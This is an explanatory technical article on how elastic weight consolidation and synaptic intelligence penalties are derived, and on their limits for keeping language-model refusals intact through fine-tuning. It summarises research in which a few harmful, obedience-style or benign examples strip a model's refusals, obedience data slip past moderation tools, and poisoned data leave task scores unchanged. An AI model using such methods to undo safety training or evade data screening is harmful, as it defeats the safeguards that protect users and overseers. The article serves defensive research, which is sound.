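# The quadratic approximation in elastic weight consolidation, and why it fails under targeted fine-tuning

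## How fine-tuning erases what a model learned before

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, limits how much a neural network forgets when it is trained on something new. It adds a training penalty that grows as the network's weights move away from their earlier values, and grows fastest for the weights that mattered most to the earlier training. Synaptic intelligence (SI), which Zenke and colleagues published the same year, uses the same kind of penalty and differs mainly in how it estimates which weights mattered. Both groups designed their methods for networks that learn one task after another. Researchers have since tried such penalties on language models, hoping to preserve a model's refusals of dangerous requests while a customer trains it for another task.

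### Training as descent on a loss

A neural network computes its output by doing arithmetic on its input and a set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A mid-sized language model has several billion weights. The list of all of them, θ, is a single point in a space with one axis per weight.

Training uses a score, the loss L(θ), for how badly the network does on a set of examples. A language model produces text piece by piece, assigning a probability to each possible next piece. Its loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the text it should have produced. The loss is 0 if the model assigns probability 1 to a correct reply, and about 4.6 if it assigns probability 0.01.

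The gradient, ∇L(θ), is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. Gradient descent takes a small step against the slope, over and over:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Training settles near a minimum, a point where every slope is close to zero and no small move lowers the loss. The loss around a minimum is usually shaped like a bowl, steep in some directions and almost flat in others.

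Fine-tuning continues training from a finished model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. The weights at the start are the anchor, θ\*, and the difference between the current weights and the anchor is the displacement, δ = θ − θ\*. Fine-tuning searches for the δ that makes the new examples most probable. Its objective contains the loss on the new data (the new loss) but no term for the loss on what the network learned before (the old loss).

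### Catastrophic forgetting and continual learning

Fine-tuning can erase earlier learning even in a model with two weights. Suppose the old task depends only on the first weight, with loss (w₁ − 1)², and training on it stopped at w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0. The new task has loss (w₁ + w₂ − 3)². This loss has the same slope along both weights, so gradient descent moves them equally and stops at w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1. That solves the new task but raises the old loss from 0 to 1.

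That damage was avoidable, because both losses are zero at w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2. But the gradient of the new loss does not favour that point over other solutions. Penalizing changes to w₁ while leaving w₂ free would have steered training there, which is the idea behind EWC.

Catastrophic forgetting happens when training on a new task overwrites weights that an old task depended on. The field of continual learning tries to prevent it. In the field's standard problem, one network must learn a sequence of tasks without getting worse at the earlier ones. The strict version makes the old data unavailable once the new task arrives, which rules out the simplest remedy of training on all the tasks at once. Looser versions let the trainer keep a small set of old examples and mix them into the new data, which is called replay. A penalty on changes to the weights needs no old examples, because it uses only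 the anchor weights and a list of how important each weight is.

### Refusal as the first task

Before releasing a chat model, developers train it to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave as they specify. This stage, called safety alignment, may use example refusals or people's judgements of which replies are better. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats safety alignment as the first task in a continual-learning sequence and a customer's later fine-tuning as the second. Fine-tuning then succeeds if the model learns the customer's task and its loss on the safety data is still about what it was at the anchor.

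An image classifier forgetting an earlier task is a useful but imperfect analogy for a language model losing its refusals. The classifier might lose its accuracy a few points at a time, whereas earlier work found that refusals collapse abruptly at the edges of a safe region of weights. For this reason, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) requires the weights to stay inside that region throughout training. People's motives also differ, since hardly anyone has a reason to train a digit recogniser to misread digits, but many people would like a language model that answers everything.

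The usual measure of the damage is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. For a set H of such requests,

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the judge rates the reply to } x \text{ unsafe}\big]$$

The judge is usually another language model. Results from two papers are strictly comparable only if both papers used the same requests and the same judge, and often they did not.

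Fine-tuning can be benign, poisoned or harmful, depending on the data. Benign fine-tuning uses only harmless data, such as maths problems. Poisoned fine-tuning mixes some harmful examples into harmless data, and the poison ratio is the share of examples that are harmful. Harmful fine-tuning uses only harmful examples.

### The 2023 demonstration

The standard early evidence comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They studied OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could access only through the company's fine-tuning service, and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights anyone could download. Their test set held 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories drawn from the two companies' usage policies. They reported a harmfulness rate, the share of replies to which a GPT-4 judge gave the worst of five scores, which is similar to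 ASR.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of obedience, none openly harmful | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (general instructions, benign) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions, benign) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

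(The starting values differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.)

The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents. On Llama-2, it took five gradient steps on the ten examples, whereas safety tuning uses thousands or millions of examples. The fine-tuned models also answered kinds of harmful requests that were not in the fine-tuning data.

The row for obedience examples doesn't fit the three-way division very well, because the content looks benign but the purpose was hostile. Qi and colleagues wrote those ten conversations to teach the model to prioritize following instructions, and none of the moderation tools they tried flagged any of them.

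Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations for the results in the benign rows, catastrophic forgetting and a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless, but did not run an experiment to separate them. They also listed regularised fine-tuning as a possible remedy, citing the EWC paper among others, and left testing it to others.

### The problem in 2026

Both of those models are now old, but better alignment training has not closed the gap for open models of moderate size. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, and its ASR rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Extra safety training beforehand gave poor protection. The ASR of a version trained on 256 additional safety examples went from 0% to 85.7%, and that of a version trained on about 10,000 went from 0% to 59.6%. The first model's score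 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less, from 68.6% to 55.0%.

Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples chosen because their gradients least resembled those of harmful data. The attack success rate still ended above 52%, so fine-tuning data evidently need not be covertly harmful to make a model vulnerable to attack.

The damage depends heavily on the set-up, so an attack success rate (ASR) for "benign fine-tuning" means little without the settings used. Guo and colleagues got an ASR of 66.9% from the same Llama model after training it on 100 examples from Dolly. Bach and colleagues trained it on 3,000 random examples from the same dataset and got 9.8%, up from 3.2%. Bach and colleagues used a lower learning rate, fewer passes through the data and a different set of test requests, but their paper does not show how much each contributed to the difference. Qi and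 colleagues had already found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more harm.

"Erases" may also be too strong a word. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate (ASR) back to 0% after the 100-example run, in both model families they tested. Starting the model's reply with an apology, without changing the weights, cut ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with the most safety training. That would be hard to explain if the network had lost its ability to recognise a harmful request. More likely the recognition survives but no longer controls the reply. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that fine-tuning suppressed refusal but left detection in place in models that take speech and sound as input. The result is the same for the user, but the distinction matters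 for a method that tries to locate safety in particular weights.

Poisoned data are worse still. Alssum and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B themselves, then fine-tuned it in the ordinary way on three harmless tasks, with and without harmful examples as a tenth of the data. Training on film-review sentiment alone left ASR at 6.2%. Adding the harmful examples raised it to 78.3% but barely changed accuracy on the sentiment task (95.4% against 94.5%), so a customer or provider who checked only the task score would have noticed nothing. On maths problems, the benign data alone did most of the damage, with ASR at 66.0%, against 76.7% when harmful examples were added.

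### Low-rank adaptation

Alssum and colleagues did all of this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), now a common way to fine-tune because it is cheap. Full-parameter fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each chosen weight matrix W:

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

Here s is a fixed scaling factor, and B and A are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension, the rank r, is small. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, rank 8 means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

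LoRA restricts the directions that δ can take but not its length, and the safety results look roughly like what one would expect from that. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Guo and colleagues measured an ASR of only 2.4% after LoRA training on 100 Alpaca examples, compared with 75.4% for full fine-tuning. After 5,000 examples, the ASR with LoRA was 44.8%. Their Qwen2.5 model reached only 9.1% after 5,000. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that LoRA training on maths problems weakened refusals substantially in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than openly harmful data did.

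### Who runs the training

A penalty can work only if it is in the training loss. In a hosted service, the provider aligns the model, trains it on the customer's data, and serves the result. The provider has the anchor weights and the safety data and writes the loss, so it can add any penalty it likes. The customer controls only the examples and perhaps a setting or two. With open weights, the developer publishes the anchor weights, and whoever downloads them writes the loss. A careful user might keep a penalty to guard against accidents, but someone who wants to remove the model's refusals will leave it out.

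Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by Qi and colleagues, argued that fine-tuning services bring closed models much closer to open ones in risk. That was a fair claim about services that ran ordinary fine-tuning and relied on screening the data. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 17 of the 100 harmful instructions the team tested. A stricter GPT-4 judge flagged all 100 but still passed the ten obedience examples. Harmless-looking data that weaken safety remain hard to screen out, according to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026). A penalty is attractive here because it doesn't require anyone to recognise a bad example.

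The market has been moving away from services in which the provider controls both the training loss and the weights. OpenAI announced in a May 2026 notice on *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) that it is winding down its fine-tuning platform, and the schedule in its *Deprecations* ends new training jobs for remaining customers on January 6, 2027. Other services give the provider less control. The one described in Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026) trains open-weight models for customers and then gives them the weights, so a penalty could shape only that first round of training. Snowflake's *Cortex Training* lets customers run their own training scripts on its machines, so they control the loss.

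Even in the most favourable case, where the provider controls the training and adds the penalty, the old and new losses may have no minimum in common. In the first two-weight example, both losses were zero at one point, and penalizing changes to w₁ was enough to find it. If the new loss is instead (w₁ + 1)², its minimum is at w₁ = −1, while the old loss has its minimum at w₁ = 1, and changing w₂ cannot reconcile them. The penalty can only hold w₁ somewhere between the two, at a point that depends on the strength of the penalty relative to the new loss. A penalty designed for sequences of compatible tasks may therefore not preserve the old behaviour when someone has chosen the new data to undo it.

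## From Taylor expansion to the elastic weight consolidation penalty

EWC replaces the old loss with a formula built from the anchor and the importance of each weight. Deriving that formula from the old loss takes a series of approximations, any of which can fail.

### Bayes' rule over two tasks

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, the paper that reached a journal the following year, treat training as a search for the most probable weights. Summed over the old examples, the loss is L_old(θ) = −log p(D_old | θ). Bayes' rule turns this round and gives the probability of the weights once the data are in, which statisticians call the posterior:

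$$\log p(\theta \mid D) = \log p(D \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta) - \log p(D)$$

Here p(θ) is the prior, meaning how plausible those weights were before any data. Now suppose the data come in two parts, old and new. The posterior after the old data can serve as the prior for the new data:

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_{\text{old}}, D_{\text{new}}) = \log p(D_{\text{new}} \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_{\text{old}}) - \log p(D_{\text{new}} \mid D_{\text{old}})$$

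The first term on the right is the new loss with its sign flipped. The last term does not depend on θ, so training can ignore it. (Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, points out that the original paper has log p(D_new) there. That would be right only if the two datasets were independent outright, and they are independent only for fixed weights. The slip makes no difference to the method.) Everything the old data contribute is in the middle term. So the most probable weights for both tasks are the ones that minimise

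$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) - \log p(\theta \mid D_{\text{old}})$$

and up to this point nothing is approximate. If the prior is flat, the second part is just the old loss plus a constant. EWC ignores the prior. Huszár keeps one, a bell curve around zero that corresponds to ordinary weight decay, and its only effect on the final formula is to add the same constant to every weight's importance.

We cannot write down p(θ | D_old) for all values of θ without the old data, and for a neural network it has no closed form even with the data.

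### The Taylor expansion at the anchor

What the trainer does have is the old loss in the neighbourhood of one point, the anchor, measured before the old data went away. A Taylor expansion describes a smooth function near a point by its value, slopes and curvatures there:

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta^* + \delta) = L_{\text{old}}(\theta^*) + \nabla L_{\text{old}}(\theta^*)^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{terms of third order and higher}$$

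H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives at the anchor. Its entry H_ii is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight i moves, and H_ij is the rate at which that slope changes as weight j moves.

The first term is constant. The second is zero if the anchor is a minimum, because the gradient there is zero. For small displacements the third-order terms are smaller than the second-order ones, so the derivation drops them. That leaves ½ δᵀHδ as the estimated rise in the old loss.

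This estimate is exact in the first two-weight example of the previous section, where the old loss was (w₁ − 1)². H has a 2 in its top-left entry and zeros elsewhere, so the estimated rise is δ₁². For the move that plain fine-tuning made, this equals 1, the true rise. Adding δ₁² to the new loss would have led training to the solution that both tasks share.

That worked because the old loss was quadratic. Suppose instead that a model has a single weight w, output w² and target 1, with loss ½(w² − 1)². Training stops at w = 1, where the second derivative is 4, so the quadratic estimate of the increase in loss after a move of δ is 2δ². For a move of 0.1 in either direction, the estimate is 0.02, and the true increases are 0.022 upwards and 0.018 downwards. For a move of 0.5, the estimate is 0.5, but the true increases are 0.78 upwards and 0.28 downwards.

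Dropping the slope term is riskier than people usually assume. Suppose training stopped a little early, leaving a slope of 0.1 along a weight whose curvature is 0.01. Moving that weight by 0.5 changes the old loss by 0.05 through the slope and by 0.00125 through the curvature, so the discarded term is forty times as large as the one the derivation keeps. In their digit experiments, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained on each task for a fixed amount and used the resulting weights as the anchor, as nearly everyone does.

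### The Laplace approximation

Turning the quadratic back into a probability gives

$$p(\theta \mid D_{\text{old}}) \approx \text{constant} \times \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta\right)$$

which is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with its peak at the anchor. This step is the Laplace approximation, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues took it from David MacKay's work on neural networks in the early 1990s. Aich (2021), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)*, goes through the algebra line by line and states the condition for it, that the true posterior is smooth and has most of its mass around one peak.

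The Gaussian makes the penalty easier to interpret without adding a new term. Its inverse covariance is H, so a weight with high curvature has a narrow distribution. If the weights do not interact, a curvature of 4 gives a standard deviation of 0.5, and a curvature of 0.01 gives one of 10. The old data therefore constrain the first weight tightly and the second very little.

The Gaussian approximation has two known weaknesses. Huszár notes that under some regularity conditions it becomes exact as the data grow without limit, but that with finite data it tends to make the posterior too narrow. A Gaussian centered on one set of weights also leaves out other settings that would do the old task equally well. A neural network has many of these. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections doesn't change the output.

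### The Fisher in place of the Hessian

The Hessian takes a lot of computation for a large network. At a point that is not quite a minimum, it can also be negative in some directions, and a penalty based on it would then decrease as the weights moved in those directions. EWC uses the Fisher information instead. Kirkpatrick and colleagues justify this choice by noting that the Fisher is equivalent to the second derivative of the loss near a minimum, needs only first derivatives, and is never negative in any direction.

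The Fisher is an average of squared gradients, taken at the anchor:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{old}}}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)} \left[\, g\,g^\top \right], \qquad g = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\Big|_{\theta = \theta^*}$$

To compute the Fisher information matrix, we take an input x from the old data and sample an output y from the model at the anchor. We then find the slope of y's log-probability with respect to each weight, multiply the slopes in pairs, and average the products over many inputs and outputs. The diagonal entry for weight i, F_i, is the average squared slope. It is large when a small change in the weight noticeably changes the probabilities of the model's own outputs.

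It is not obvious that squared slopes should measure curvature. The reason is a short identity, which Razvan Pascanu, the second author of the EWC paper, and Yoshua Bengio set out in the appendix to *Revisiting Natural Gradient for Deep Networks* (2013). For one weight, differentiating log p twice gives

$$-\frac{\partial^2 \log p}{\partial \theta^2} = \left(\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial \theta}\right)^2 - \frac{1}{p}\,\frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial \theta^2}$$

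We now average both sides over outputs y, weighting each by its probability p. In the last term the p cancels, leaving the second derivative of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its second derivative is 0. The average curvature of −log p therefore equals its average squared slope.

The identity holds at any weights, trained or not, provided that the outputs are sampled from the model. The Hessian of the old loss averages the same second derivatives over the outputs in the training data instead, a distinction James Martens draws in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014). So the Fisher matrix and this Hessian agree when the model, given an input from the old task, produces each output about as often as the data do. *Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning* (Henning, Cervera and colleagues, 2021) states this assumption in its derivation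 of EWC, where it treats the training labels and labels drawn from the model as samples from the same distribution.

In the one-weight model, the Fisher and the Hessian differ when the fit is imperfect. If we treat the squared loss as a Gaussian negative log-probability, the Fisher is 4w² and the Hessian is 6w² − 2. Both equal 4 at w = 1, where the model fits perfectly. If training had stopped at w = 1.2, the Fisher would be 5.76 and the Hessian 6.64.

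Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, prove a general version of this. The gap between the Fisher and the Hessian is bounded by how badly the model fits individual examples, and it disappears when the fit is perfect. They are far more doubtful about the empirical Fisher, a common shortcut that replaces the model's own outputs in the definition with the training labels.

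This derivation assumes that the old loss is a log-probability. The part of safety alignment that trains on human judgements may use a different kind of loss. Someone applying EWC to refusals therefore has to choose a set of prompts, and usually replies, to represent the old data, and the Fisher reflects only that set.

### Dropping the interactions

Written out in full, the penalty adds up a term for every pair of weights:

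$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \sum_j F_{ij}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j$$

For a model with 8 billion weights, F has 64 quintillion entries. EWC keeps the diagonal, one number per weight, and sets the rest to zero. Under the Gaussian approximation, this makes the weights independent.

A two-weight example shows the error from keeping only the diagonal of the curvature matrix. Let the old loss be (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², which depends only on the sum of the weights. All four entries of the full curvature matrix are 2. Suppose the weights start at a minimum of this loss. Raising w₁ by 0.5 and lowering w₂ by 0.5 leaves the old loss unchanged, but the diagonal formula gives a penalty of 0.5. Raising both by 0.5 increases the old loss by 1, but the penalty is still 0.5, half the actual increase.

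### The penalty

One adjustment remains. The old loss is a sum over examples and the Fisher is an average, so the Hessian of the old loss is about N_old times F, where N_old is the number of old examples. Kirkpatrick and colleagues replaced N_old with a multiplier λ that the trainer tunes. The result is the EWC objective:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

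Suppose one weight has F = 4, another has F = 0.01, and each moves by 0.5. At λ = 1, the penalty is ½ × 4 × 0.25 = 0.5 for the first weight and ½ × 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.00125 for the second, which is 400 times smaller. The second weight would have to move by 10 to incur the same penalty as the first. This matches the bell curves above, where 0.5 is one standard deviation for the first weight and a twentieth of one for the second.

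During training, the penalty acts through its slope, λF_iδ_i, which pulls each weight back towards its anchor. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare it to a spring, hence "elastic", with a different stiffness for each weight. If the new loss pushes on both weights with a constant slope of 1, the first weight comes to rest after moving 0.25 and the second after moving 100. Moving a weight by 100 would break any network, and no one expects the quadratic approximation to hold at that distance, but the formula does not rule it out. In practice, the new loss usually flattens out long before a weight moves that far.

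Raising λ scales the penalty on every weight by the same factor, so it cannot correct a weight whose F is wrong relative to the others. Bayes' rule sets λ to N_old/N_new if the trainer averages the new loss over N_new examples, as is usual. Hardly anyone uses that value, partly because the number of old examples is a poor guide to how much a trainer cares about the old task. Another reason, given in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025), is that the original paper did not specify exactly how to compute F, and the best λ can differ by orders of magnitude depending on the method.

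### What the 2016 experiments found

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of task, both small by present standards. The first was permuted MNIST, built from a standard set of handwritten digit images. Each task applies its own fixed shuffle to the pixels of every image, so it is as hard as the original but needs a different solution. The network had a few fully connected layers, and it got no further training on a task's data after moving on to the next task.

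Over three such tasks, ordinary gradient descent learned each new one but lost performance on the old ones. A penalty with the same stiffness for every weight preserved the first task much better but left the network unable to learn the second properly. With EWC, the network learned the new tasks and retained the old ones. This comparison is the best evidence in the paper that the individual F values matter and that EWC does more than slow training down. Over a longer sequence of tasks, error rates under EWC grew only modestly. Earlier attempts with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, had given reasonable results on at most two permutations.

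The Fisher values also roughly showed how the network shared its weights between tasks. Two tasks that differed only in a small patch of pixels relied on similar weights throughout the network. When nearly the whole image was shuffled, the tasks relied on different weights in the early layers but still shared weights near the output, presumably because the digit labels were the same.

The second kind of task was Atari games, played by a Deep Q-Network, which learns from screen images and the score. Each run used ten games, chosen from 19 that such an agent can learn to play at human level. The agent trained on them in random order and returned to earlier games. Human-level play counted as 1 for each game and scores were capped there, so the maximum total was 10. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1 because the agent never retained the ability to play more than one game. With EWC, it learned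 several, but its total was lower than that of ten networks each trained on one game.

The agent did this using EWC together with a separate memory of recent play for each game, a module that identified the current game, and a small number of weights reserved for each game. The penalty for each game began only after the agent had played 20 million frames of it, with λ set to 400.

To find out why the agent fell short of ten separate networks, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on one game, added random noise to its weights and measured its score. Noise spread evenly over all the weights did the most harm. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values did less, so the Fisher does carry information about importance. They then added noise only in directions where the Fisher was zero. Under the approximation this should have had no effect, but it did as much harm as the noise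 concentrated on low-Fisher weights. The pattern was the same whichever game the agent had learned.

"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" concluded that the method was over-confident about some weights being unimportant, and that this was likely its chief limitation. The paper did not consider hostile training data. The failure appeared under random noise, which is a much weaker test than an optimiser whose training loss pushes it to change exactly those weights.

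Later work has mostly confirmed the basic result on tasks of this size. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) published a replication under the original title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. On permuted and rotated digits, they found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting and slightly slowed the learning of new tasks. Van de Ven split CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, into five tasks of two classes each. Final average accuracy was 69.5% with no protection and 84.9% with EWC and an exactly computed Fisher.

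In van de Ven's tests, the network had a separate output layer for each task and was told which one to use. Henning and colleagues report that EWC does poorly when the network has to infer which task an input belongs to and a single output layer grows with each task. A language model is closer to the second situation in one respect, because it uses the same output layer for a maths problem and for a request it ought to refuse, and has only the text to distinguish them.

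### Three or more tasks

Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived their penalty for two tasks. For a third task, they proposed keeping the weights close to both earlier anchors, with one penalty around each. Huszár showed that this does not follow from the derivation. The second anchor already takes the first task into account because it results from training under the first penalty, so a separate penalty around the first anchor counts the first task's data twice.

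A one-weight example shows the error. Let the loss on task A be ½θ², with its minimum at 0, and the loss on task B be ½(θ − 2)², with its minimum at 2. Both have curvature 1. After task A the anchor is 0. Training on B with the EWC penalty at λ = 1 ends at θ = 1, which also minimises the sum of the two true losses. When task C arrives, that sum is (θ − 1)² plus a constant, so the right penalty is (θ − 1)². Adding separate penalties, ½θ² around the first anchor and ½(θ − 1)² around the second, gives the same curvature but puts the minimum at 0.5, which pulls the weight towards task A without any justification from the data.

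Repeating the Taylor expansion around the latest anchor gives Huszár's version, in which the importances add up and there is only one centre:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \Big(\sum_{t} \lambda_t F_{t,i}\Big)\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*,\text{latest}})^2$$

The inner sum runs over all the earlier tasks t. This version also saves memory, because the trainer keeps only one anchor and one running total of importances, however many tasks there are. Huszár gives a second version, with a separate penalty for each task and corrected centres, for trainers who expect to revisit an old dataset. In the one-weight case, the corrected centre for task B is 2, where B's own loss is lowest.

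Huszár (2018), in *Note on the quadratic penalties in elastic weight consolidation*, raised the objection with the journal that had published the method, though he called the method "remarkably effective". Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2018), in *Reply to Huszár*, defended the original penalty as "empirically valid". Both can be right because, as Huszár had already observed, anyone who tunes a separate λ for each task can cancel the bias without noticing it. Huszár's version has prevailed on the mathematics, and van de Ven uses it under the name online EWC, as do Henning and colleagues.

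The bias might be welcome for safety alignment, since a provider that fine-tunes a model several times would presumably want the first task, refusal, to outweigh the later ones. The single penalty can also do this, with a larger λ for the refusal data. But its centre moves with each round of training, so if the first customer's data removed some refusals, the penalty in the second round protects the damaged weights.

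### Six premises

The EWC penalty is a good stand-in for the old loss if the following hold.

1. The anchor is a minimum of the old loss. Otherwise the slope term in the Taylor expansion does not vanish, and for small moves it can outweigh the whole penalty.
2. The displacement is small. The first term that the expansion drops grows with the cube of the displacement, and the penalty only with its square.
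3. The Fisher equals the curvature of the old loss at the anchor. This needs the model's own outputs to be distributed like those in the old data.
4. Interactions between weights can be dropped, so that the cost of moving many weights together is the sum of the costs of moving each one alone.
5. The data behind the Fisher represent the behaviour to be kept. A weight that matters only for requests missing from those data gets an importance near zero, however exact the calculation.
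6. The new loss has good solutions near the anchor, and the trainer keeps the penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argued for the first half on the ground that a network with more weights than it needs probably has a solution to the new task close to the old one. They had no need to argue for the second half, because the people who wanted the old tasks kept were the ones running the training.

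## How synaptic intelligence measures importance along the training path

EWC measures importance at the anchor, after the earlier training is over. Synaptic intelligence (SI) measures it during that training, from how much each weight's movement lowered the loss. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017) took the idea from biology in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*. Because a real synapse has complicated internal machinery while an artificial weight is a single number, they gave each weight three numbers: its current value, its value at the end of the last task, and a running estimate of its importance.

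### Credit for each step

When training takes a small step, the loss changes by roughly the sum, over all weights, of slope times movement. Each term in that sum belongs to one weight. SI adds up a weight's terms over the whole of the earlier training and flips the sign, so that a fall in the loss counts as positive credit:

$$\omega_k = -\sum_t g_k(t)\,\Delta\theta_k(t)$$

Here g_k(t) is the slope of the loss along weight k at step t, and Δθ_k(t) is how far the weight moved in that step. If the slope is −2 and the step raises the weight by 0.01, the weight's credit for that step is 0.02. If the slopes are exact and the steps are tiny, the credits of all the weights add up to the total fall in the loss.

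A weight can earn the same credit by travelling a long way down a gentle slope or a short way down a steep one, and only the second kind needs a stiff spring. SI therefore divides the credit by the square of the weight's total movement, from its starting value to the anchor:

$$\Omega_k = \frac{\omega_k}{(\theta_k^* - \theta_k^{\text{start}})^2 + \xi}$$

The damping constant ξ is a small positive number that keeps the result finite when a weight ends up almost where it began. Ω_k is the estimated importance, and it enters a quadratic penalty much like EWC's:

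$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + c\sum_k \Omega_k\,\delta_k^2$$

SI's penalty strength is c, with no factor of ½. Zenke and colleagues note that c = 1 would weigh old and new tasks equally if the credits were exact, but that noise usually requires a smaller value. After several tasks, SI adds up the importances and centres the penalty only on the latest anchor. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) likens this structure to online EWC.

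SI reuses gradients that training computes anyway, so it needs no separate pass over the old data. Its formula also doesn't require the old loss to be a log-probability, whereas EWC's use of the Fisher information does. This should make SI suitable for the part of safety alignment that trains on human judgements.

### Where the measure is exact

Take one weight with old loss ½h(θ − θ\*)², where h is the curvature, and start training at distance d from the minimum. At distance x the slope is hx. Adding up slope times movement from d down to 0 gives a credit of ½hd², which is simply the loss at the start. With ξ at zero, dividing by d² leaves ½h. At c = 1 the penalty is then ½hδ², which is the old loss itself. For h = 4 and d = 0.5, the credit is 0.5 and the importance is 2. (One formula in the paper, for the case where weights do not interact, drops the ½ that the paper's own general formula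 gives.)

The result holds only if the steps are small. A single jump from the start to the minimum would multiply the initial slope, hd, by the whole distance, d, giving hd², which is twice the actual decrease in loss.

When weights interact, SI's penalty can differ from both the true change in loss and EWC's estimate. For the old loss (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² from the previous section, EWC's diagonal formula gives a penalty of 0.5 both for a harmless move (one weight up by 0.5, the other down by 0.5) and for one that raises the loss by 1 (both up by 0.5). Suppose training started at w₁ = w₂ = 0 and ended at w₁ = w₂ = 0.5. SI attributes half of the total fall of 1 to each weight, and dividing by the squared distance each weight moved, 0.25, gives each an importance of 2. SI's penalty is then 1 for both moves, which is correct for the harmful one but should be 0 for the harmless one.

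Zenke and colleagues say that when the loss curves in only one direction, as it does here, the normalised importances become the diagonal of the Hessian. That is true up to a factor of ½ if one divides every credit by the squared length of the whole movement, 0.5 in this example. Their formula instead divides each credit by that weight's own squared movement, which doubles the result.

The curved example from the previous section shows the difference between the two methods more clearly. The weight is w, the loss is ½(w² − 1)², and the curvature at w = 1 is 4, so an exact local measure would give an importance of 2. If training moved the weight from 0.5 to 1, the loss fell by 0.28 and SI's importance is 1.1. If training moved it from 1.5 to 1, the loss fell by 0.78 and the importance is 3.1, nearly three times as large for the same anchor. In the first case, SI's penalty for moving the weight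 by 0.5 in either direction is 0.28. That equals the increase in loss from going back to 0.5, but it is only about a third of the increase from moving on to 1.5.

Zenke and colleagues designed the synaptic intelligence (SI) penalty as a quadratic with its minimum at the anchor that reproduces the total fall in loss over the total movement. They distinguished it from a quadratic that matches the curvature at the anchor. SI therefore doesn't rely on a Taylor expansion. It can be more accurate than the curvature-matching quadratic for a large move back along the training path, but new training has no particular reason to retrace that path.

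### The 2017 experiments

Zenke and colleagues tested SI on image classifiers. The first test split the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each. Without a penalty, accuracy on the first two tasks fell to chance by the end, but with SI it declined only slightly. On ten tasks of permuted MNIST, the shuffled-pixel benchmark from the EWC paper, SI kept accuracy high throughout and close to that of a network trained on all the data at once. The results were comparable with EWC's, though the EWC figures came from the EWC paper instead of a fresh run.

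The third test trained a network on CIFAR-10 and then on five groups of ten classes from CIFAR-100, a similar photograph set with more classes. The penalty helped on every task except the last. The network also did at least as well as networks trained from scratch on each later task alone, so the old weights helped it learn from small datasets.

Zenke and colleagues suggested that SI and EWC performed alike because their importance measures are correlated, but they did not explain the correlation. They said not to expect a simple relation between SI's importance and the curvature at the end of training when the loss is not quadratic.

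### What gradient noise does

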